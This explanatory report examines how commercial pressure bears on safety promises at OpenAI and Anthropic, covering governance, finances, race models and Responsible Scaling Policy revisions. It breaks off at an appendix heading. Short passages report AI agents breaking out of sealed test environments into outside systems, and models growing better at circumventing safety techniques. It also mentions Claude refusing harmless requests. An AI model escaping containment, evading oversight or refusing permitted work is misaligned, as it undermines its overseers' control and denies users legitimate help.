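# Commercial pressure and safety promises at AI companies founded on caution, and what resignations reveal

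## Which AI companies were founded on caution, and what did they promise?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American artificial intelligence (AI) companies, best known for the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their founders thought advanced AI could do enormous harm, and both companies told the public they existed to build it more carefully than others would. They now compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. Anthropic completed its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the public, on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI reportedly plans one for 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

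Some employees have left the two companies and given safety as a reason. Outsiders see little of what happens inside, so they often treat these resignations as a sign that the companies are breaking their promises. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what the companies promised, who could hold them to it, and how much the departing employees could see.

### The founding stories

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its nonprofit form was the main safeguard. OpenAI (2015) argued that research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" could aim at the good of humanity as a whole. It also argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, there ought to be a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone above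 its own interest.

Donations were not enough to fund OpenAI's work. In 2019 it said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and it set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, with anything above it reserved for the nonprofit. OpenAI later presented the cap as a safety measure in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, reasoning that shareholders with limited returns would have less reason to risk a catastrophically dangerous release.

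Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had also left OpenAI. Anthropic took investors' money from the start, so it could not claim to have no profit motive. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

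Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that product schedules would not put pressure on its research.

### The OpenAI Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles rather than a legal corporate charter. In it, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI worried that the last stretch of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance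 of the other project succeeding within two years.

The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival qualifies, so OpenAI would judge for itself when to stop competing. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. The promise to stop competing is also in tension with the Charter's commitment to stay near the front in AI development. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

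*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI, none of which mentions the earlier promise to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. The closest Altman comes is saying that he expects OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also reserves the right to change positions, and promises to be open about when and why. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the official mission statement also lost its reference to safety in 2024.

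The Charter still has some legal footing, though. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with state officials that the new company would adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still holds to the stop-and-assist clause and to describe how it has prepared to follow it.

### Who controls OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, removed the cap on returns, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation controls the company through special rights to appoint every director and replace them at any time.

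The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, let the plan through in return for 20 concessions. The company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

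That is a lot of power on paper, but nearly the same people sit on the Foundation's and the company's boards, so the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. At first, only Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that it had not. The Foundation has since announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who will attend the company's board meetings without a vote. There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff.

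OpenAI's history also gives a reason to doubt that formal control guarantees actual control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety. The directors had the legal right to do so, but nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board had to take him back, as Fortune (2026) recounted.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is controlled through two special shares that carry no claim on profits. The company describes them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before listing.

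Anthropic's Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and it belongs to a company that seven co-founders own together. Public investors share the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Class F votes follow the split among public shareholders if the founders cannot reach a majority, and the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member of the group, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

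The other is the Class T share, which belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created the Trust because public benefit status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust fills four of the seven board seats, one of them subject to an additional approval, and that the general vote, which the founders control in practice, fills the other three. The trustees choose their own successors. When Anthropic filed, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They do not run the company or set its strategy.

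Critics have questioned for years how much Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do against the wishes of everyone else. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees, who have their own class of voting shares, side with them. On that reading, the threat to the Trust's independence comes more from inside the company than from outside investors. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

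*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post from shortly before the listing, found that the Trust had left one of its four board seats empty since May and so lacked the majority it was entitled to. The board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and under the rules then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

### The race to the top

Anthropic uses an argument called the "race to the top" to explain why people who fear a technology would build it. The argument is roughly as follows.

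1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not cautious people take part.
2. A cautious company at the frontier can study the dangers at first hand, and it gets a hearing from governments and rivals.
3. When that company adopts a good practice and still prospers, customers, employees and regulators come to expect the same from its rivals, who copy it.
4. The company can stay at the frontier without picking up its rivals' habits in turn.
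5. The field is therefore safer with the company in it, even allowing for the extra competition it brings.

AI companies do copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules for handling dangerous models, in September 2023, and OpenAI had published a similar policy by December. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* credits Anthropic with more or less inventing this kind of policy.

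Step 4 is the weakest. Frontier models cost billions of dollars, and the money comes from investors and customers, who both want products. OpenAI reasoned in much the same way in 2018, when it insisted on being at the cutting edge, and by 2025 it had given up its cap on profits. OpenAI is only one example, but the mechanism is general. If competition for customers and staff can push rivals towards Anthropic's practices, it can also push Anthropic towards theirs. Mowshowitz sees signs of this in the S-1. By his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI faster, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

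An episode from early 2026 provides mixed evidence. Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. Desmarais reported that the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic still stayed at the frontier, which counts in favour of step 4. But instead of also refusing, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and some users switched from ChatGPT to Claude in protest.

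### Four kinds of promise

Much of what the two companies have promised is in their safety frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typically, the developer picks a few dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models against these thresholds and lists the safeguards required for any model that crosses one.

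A framework is only one way for a company to make a promise, and outsiders need to know what stops the company from breaking that promise.

| Kind of promise | What holds it in place | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Reputation | Altman's principle of erring on the side of caution under uncertainty |
| Policy the company may amend | The company's own procedures, and embarrassment at changing them | The RSP; the Preparedness Framework |
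| Conditional commitment | The same, and only while the condition holds | OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a safer project |
| Charter, contract or law | Courts, regulators or holders of special voting rights | The Trust's power to elect directors; OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general |

A conditional commitment requires nothing of a company until its rivals agree to act too, unlike a unilateral one, which the company keeps whatever they do. The difference is easy to miss in a press release. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as committing Anthropic to slow its development only if the whole industry does.

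A firmly worded promise is not necessarily enforceable. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says "We commit", but only the company's reputation backed those words until the 2025 agreements gave state officials some authority over them. A weaker document can also carry more legal force than a stronger one. California's AI safety law, SB 53, exposes a developer to penalties for breaking its own published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law, and Not For Private Gain describes it as narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework.

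### What people inside can see

An employee of a frontier developer sees only part of the company, depending largely on their team. Companies divide their teams differently and change the divisions over time, but four kinds of team recur in accounts of departures.

Pretraining teams run the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text and other data. Their members are among the first to know how big the next model is and how quickly the models are improving. They may not know how the model later did on safety tests, or what managers said when they decided to release it.

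Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, and look for deception and other misbehaviour. They see the failures firsthand and know how much computing power and time the company gives them for this work. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitoring that catch misuse once customers are using a model. Launch dates directly affect their work, so they are well placed to say whether a release was rushed. Policy staff deal with governments and help draft public commitments. They can compare what the company tells outsiders with what it says internally, but they usually accept the technical evidence without checking it themselves.

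Even someone who sees the crucial fact may not recognise its importance. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents, models working through tasks on their own, were swapping messages between test environments that should have been sealed off from each other. According to Not For Private Gain, nobody grasped what this meant, and agents later broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is still not public whether the board's safety committee had heard about the earlier failures. So a pretraining researcher who resigns over the speed of progress has seen that speed first-hand, but may know little more about the safeguards than a well-informed outsider.

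## How does commercial pressure reach decisions about safety?

Commercial pressure can change a safety decision without anyone telling staff to cut corners. A company that has agreed to pay for computing power years ahead needs its next model to earn money on schedule, so delaying it for two more months of testing costs money. Outsiders can now estimate part of that cost for Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares.

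### What the two companies earn and owe

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and published the full S-1 on 26 October. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of the same period in 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of the $80.7 billion net loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. The ordinary business lost $693 million but generated $3.9 billion in cash. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while Mowshowitz put them at $131 billion.

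A week later Anthropic amended the filing to add third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute (computing power) rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme. The amendment also put Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease over roughly the next two decades at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

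Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They opened at $111.50 and ended the first day just above $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but its listing is further off. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI wants up to $20 billion from private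 investors at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected. It had raised about $11 billion by early December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). The revenue and loss figures below come from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

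| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter | $50 billion a year, at November's pace |
| Growth | 47% from the second quarter to the third, after 144% the quarter before | About 50% from the second quarter to the third, then flat for two months |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Latest fundraising | $81.3 billion from the listing | About $11 billion of the $20 billion sought |
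| Shares | On Nasdaq since 19 November | Listing planned for the first half of 2027 |

The revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's includes a projection of how much customers will use its products. (Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion.) The losses are more informative. The $11 billion that OpenAI has raised in its current round would not cover one quarter's operating loss, while Anthropic could lose money at its third-quarter rate for decades before running out of cash. If financial need drives companies to release early, OpenAI should face that pressure first. Anthropic's difficulty will come later, from the purchases it has committed to make.

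### Compute contracts

Tully counted seven infrastructure contracts in the original S-1, worth $630 billion in total, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount and must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. The full $895.4 billion equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Cash in hand plus the money raised by the listing would cover less than a quarter of it, so the rest has to come from future customers or investors.

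Anthropic's customers can leave faster than Anthropic can get out of its computing contracts. According to the filing warnings reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly, while some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. If Anthropic missed certain obligations, it could also trigger defaults elsewhere and lose access to the computers it runs on. Signing fewer long contracts could be expensive too. Anthropic had underestimated its needs before, and the third-quarter loss came largely from renting compute at short-notice prices.

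A contract like this would affect safety decisions mostly because the company would need to have a leading model on sale at all times. OpenAI's revenue stalled this autumn largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers, according to the *Journal*'s sources. Mowshowitz traces Anthropic's slower third quarter to users disliking several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. In both cases, weak models hurt sales within months. Keeping a model in testing while a rival's is on sale could also hurt sales, and the company would still have to pay for its compute.

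That argument is based on incentives, and there is no public record of either company choosing a model's release date because of its compute bill.

### Launch dates, staff and computing power

There is better evidence that launch dates can shorten testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference.

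Companies don't always give way to this pressure. Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and both companies paused some training in 2026 after their models broke into outside systems during tests. But the pauses did not end the competition to build more powerful models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra. The article also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that companies which believe their technology could cause human extinction keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

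Safety teams also compete with product teams for people and processors, and using a processor for safety experiments means giving up the money it could earn now by serving paying customers. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team never got that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

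OpenAI wants employees to look for ways to raise short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). This is weak evidence about safety because both goals are commercial, though most safety research serves neither.

### Employees' shares

Employees of both companies own shares or hope to, so the people best placed to object to a launch have a financial reason to want it. When Anthropic listed, staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, as Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). At that day's closing price of about $97, an employee with 10,000 shares could sell about $97,000 worth and keep about $873,000 in Anthropic stock. If she then argued for a delay that cut the share price by a tenth, she would lose about $87,000.

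The nearest thing to a documented case is the staff revolt over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. His removal put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that the company was preparing at a valuation of about $86 billion. Staff did not necessarily revolt for the money, since many were loyal to Altman and the board had barely explained its decision. But a board that acts on safety grounds has to deal with employees whose savings depend on the outcome, and the board of a listed company may also face a public fall in its share price.

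### Customers who want fewer limits

A safeguard may block work that a customer considers legitimate. The largest known dispute of this kind is over military use of Claude, where Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. It also reports that a divided appeals panel upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

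Anthropic kept its limits that time. Ordinary customers have had more success with a smaller complaint, that Claude refused harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the new models did this less often. Reducing such refusals doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, but customers complain only about the useless refusals, and it takes a lot of testing to tell those from the useful ones.

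In its S-1, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Applied to the first half of the year alone, that is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Stricter checks at the start would have cost it some of that money, as well as revenue from honest customers rejected by mistake. Anthropic also relied on its top five customers for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months.

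### What Anthropic tells investors about mission and profit

Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that it is a public benefit corporation, and concedes further in that its commercial aims and its safety work may conflict. In a passage that Mills quotes, it says that its success depends largely on having the best frontier model, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. It expects costs to rise and losses to continue. It also warns that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and have become better at getting around some safety techniques. As a result, it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

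Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over one that was left out, so a warning that profit might take priority over safety is not an admission that it has. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, adds that the filing presents catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as risks to the company and its shareholders.

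Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to give up money for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors have had too little warning that Anthropic might someday sacrifice their returns. Or Anthropic may be less willing to do so than its safety staff believe. Readers can't tell from the S-1 which is true.

In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy that brings extra safety rules. Mowshowitz reads the company's business plan as depending on that same acceleration. If he is right, crossing the threshold could soon test how Anthropic handles commercial pressure, because it would raise expected revenue and call for more caution at the same time.

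### A two-company game

Suppose companies A and B each have a nearly finished model and must release it now or wait for more safety tests. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for each company, counting both its profit and its own fear of disaster.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

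If company B waits, company A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better to release whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to wait and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless and both sincerely want everyone to slow down.

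Waiting becomes stable if each company can see what the other does and answers a release immediately with its own. If A releases first, B follows at once, so A gets 2 instead of 4. It would have got 3 by waiting. The companies still need some confidence in each other, since a company that expects its rival to release no matter what should release too.

The arrangement fails if B takes too long to notice that A has stopped waiting. Let d be the share of the period in which A has the market to itself before B notices and responds. A earns 4 for that share and 2 for the rest, or 2 + 2d, which beats the 3 from waiting when d is more than one half. A bigger prize for being first lowers this threshold. If being alone on the market is worth 12 instead of 4, the threshold falls to one tenth. And if A gains a lead that nobody can close, for example because its AI speeds up its own research, B's response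 comes too late to matter.

Even if companies A and B can monitor each other perfectly, a third company can break their agreement to delay release. If Google releases a model, A and B each do better to release too. They can threaten to do so in advance, but carrying out the threat would end the delay for everyone. The agreement therefore has to include every company that could plausibly release a comparable model.

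I would add that the game is kinder to the companies than reality is.

A release is public within hours, but nobody outside a company can see that it ran a test for one week instead of six, or how it uses a model internally before launch. The incentive to abandon shared caution is strongest for these choices, because outsiders discover them late or never. Independent evaluators working inside each company would help, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a promise to admit them whatever rivals do. Anthropic's move to conditional commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy follows the same reasoning as the game, in which a company that waits alone gets a payoff of 1. A July 2026 letter follows that reasoning too. In it, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

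### Published models of AI races

The best-known model of this kind is *Racing to the precipice*, published in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as disaster).

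Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − L. Winning that way is worth at most s − L to the other team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it stays back as long as s is no more than L/e. That is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the limit is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.05, the limit falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

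Close races are therefore more dangerous. Extra teams tend to make a race closer. If each team's capability is drawn at random from a range in which every value is equally likely, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are. In the Oxford model, teams learn this before a race that somebody wins for good, so they can work out exactly how much safety they have to give up. In the two-company game, by contrast, observation makes waiting possible because the companies see one another's actions and still have time to respond. Published test scores that show two companies are nearly equal could therefore increase the danger, while inspections of how carefully each one tests could reduce it.

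Neither model has evidence behind its numbers. Their assumption that safety always costs speed is also open to dispute.

### The case that caution pays

Suppose customers pay for caution, so that a reputation for care adds 2 to the payoff of a company that waits, whatever its rival does. Waiting then yields 5 if the rival waits and 3 if the rival releases, while releasing yields 4 and 2 in the same cases. Each company now waits for purely commercial reasons.

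This argument has some merit, because businesses have more to lose from an unreliable model than someone chatting at home, and they are now the most important customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses provide most of the company's revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Anthropic, which has promoted its caution more than any rival, had 11,900 customers worth over $100,000 a year at the end of September, up from 950 a year earlier. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters despite its dispute with the Pentagon.

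But it is hard to say how much Anthropic's caution contributed to that growth. Landymore credits the company's leaner operation and its hold on the business market. Buyers also seem to care most about capability. Growth slowed over the summer when customers found Anthropic's models less impressive, though its reputation for safety had not obviously changed.

Customers also want particular kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions, protects the bank's data and doesn't delete its files, because the bank bears the loss if the model fails. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. Competition can therefore reward the first kind of work well, while the second depends on the company's conscience or the law.

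Executives at both companies go further and deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan, who reported this in September, added that the consequences can be more severe when such models do stray. Expected harm is the frequency of misbehaviour multiplied by its average severity. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does five times as much damage each time, the expected harm is two and a half times as great. To estimate that harm, a company would also need to measure misbehaviour reliably, an ability that Anthropic tells investors may decline.

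Perhaps the strongest commercial reason for caution is the risk of losing employees. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, many of whom joined because of its safety mission. It warns investors that morale could fall and people could leave if they come to feel it isn't living up to its values. Such engineers are scarce, and rivals would gladly hire them. A company that expects resignations over a rushed launch has to consider them when deciding whether to go ahead.

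## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

For more than two years Anthropic publicly promised to stop training or releasing any model it could not make safe enough. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its main reason was that if a careful company stops while careless competitors carry on, the careless ones set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals.

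### How the first version worked

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, when its models could do little more than chat. It wanted to settle what it would do about dangers that did not exist yet, so it wrote the policy as if-then rules. A model that reached the threshold for a dangerous capability needed a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were.

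The threat of a pause gave everyone at the company, including people who cared mainly about the launch, a reason to finish the safeguards on time. Anthropic (2026) credits this pressure with producing its ASL-3 protections, which it switched on in May 2025. They include classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers to block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

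The promise was vaguer about more powerful models. Anthropic had promised to pause until it met its safety standards, but it deliberately left the standards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to write them later with governments' help.

Version 1.0 also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it, so ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified.

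### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the pause but loosened other requirements. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the changes. Anthropic now had to test its models thoroughly every six months instead of every three, or sooner if a model had grown enough. It no longer had to leave a fixed safety margin, equal to a sixfold scaling-up of the model, between its tests and the danger they were meant to catch. A model that could copy itself and survive on its own would now prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

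Other changes made the policy tougher. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also had to make a positive case that a model was still far from each threshold, instead of running a fixed list of tests.

Anthropic greatly widened the exception for rivals. Williams and Freund report that the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This exception, which appeared in a footnote, made every promise in the policy conditional in principle.

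Anthropic (2026) admitted in a log of its revisions that it had not fully kept to version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, which seems fair for a three-day delay. But it responded to the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing the rule in each case.

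Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold into two levels. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick for bypassing the safeguards than through a stolen copy. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the same month that the standard first applied to one of its models.

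After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took that sentence as Anthropic's promise to pause.

### Version 3.0 beside the old text

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, appeared two weeks after Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, resigned. Its largest change is to separate what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of the earlier promise is now among the recommendations for the industry.

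| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Do not train or deploy | Delay in two situations, both defined by competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels beyond current capabilities | Plans for the next level only |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, with a written case at the lower one that risks are acceptable | One threshold, close to the old upper one; the written case becomes advice to the industry |
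| Theft of a model by a state | Protection required at a later tier, never clearly defined | Advice to the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert input on assessments | Published external review in some cases |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever anyone else does. They also found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with a reference to hacking, which it had been assessing without treating it as a formal category. Anthropic did not explain why. Leaving out hacking looks odd in hindsight, since Anthropic held back its Mythos model that spring because of the model's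 hacking ability.

In exchange, Anthropic took on three new duties.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and promises to grade itself in public, though it also describes them as "not hard commitments". It has met several. By April it had met its goal of launching a set of unconventional security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, nearly three months early. The goal was for the system to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. That is a real test with a measurable result, but Anthropic sets the goals itself, and launching a project is a much easier one to meet.

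In risk reports, which are broader, Anthropic must describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and how well its safeguards work, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Unlike the old policy, the new one also requires Anthropic to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

External reviewers see a report with few or no redactions and publish their own assessment. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic can stop them from disclosing its secrets but can't restrict their conclusions. But version 3.0 required a review only if the report covered a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and the public version left out too much for readers to judge it. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

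### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix on competitors sets out the two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay. Both concern highly capable models.

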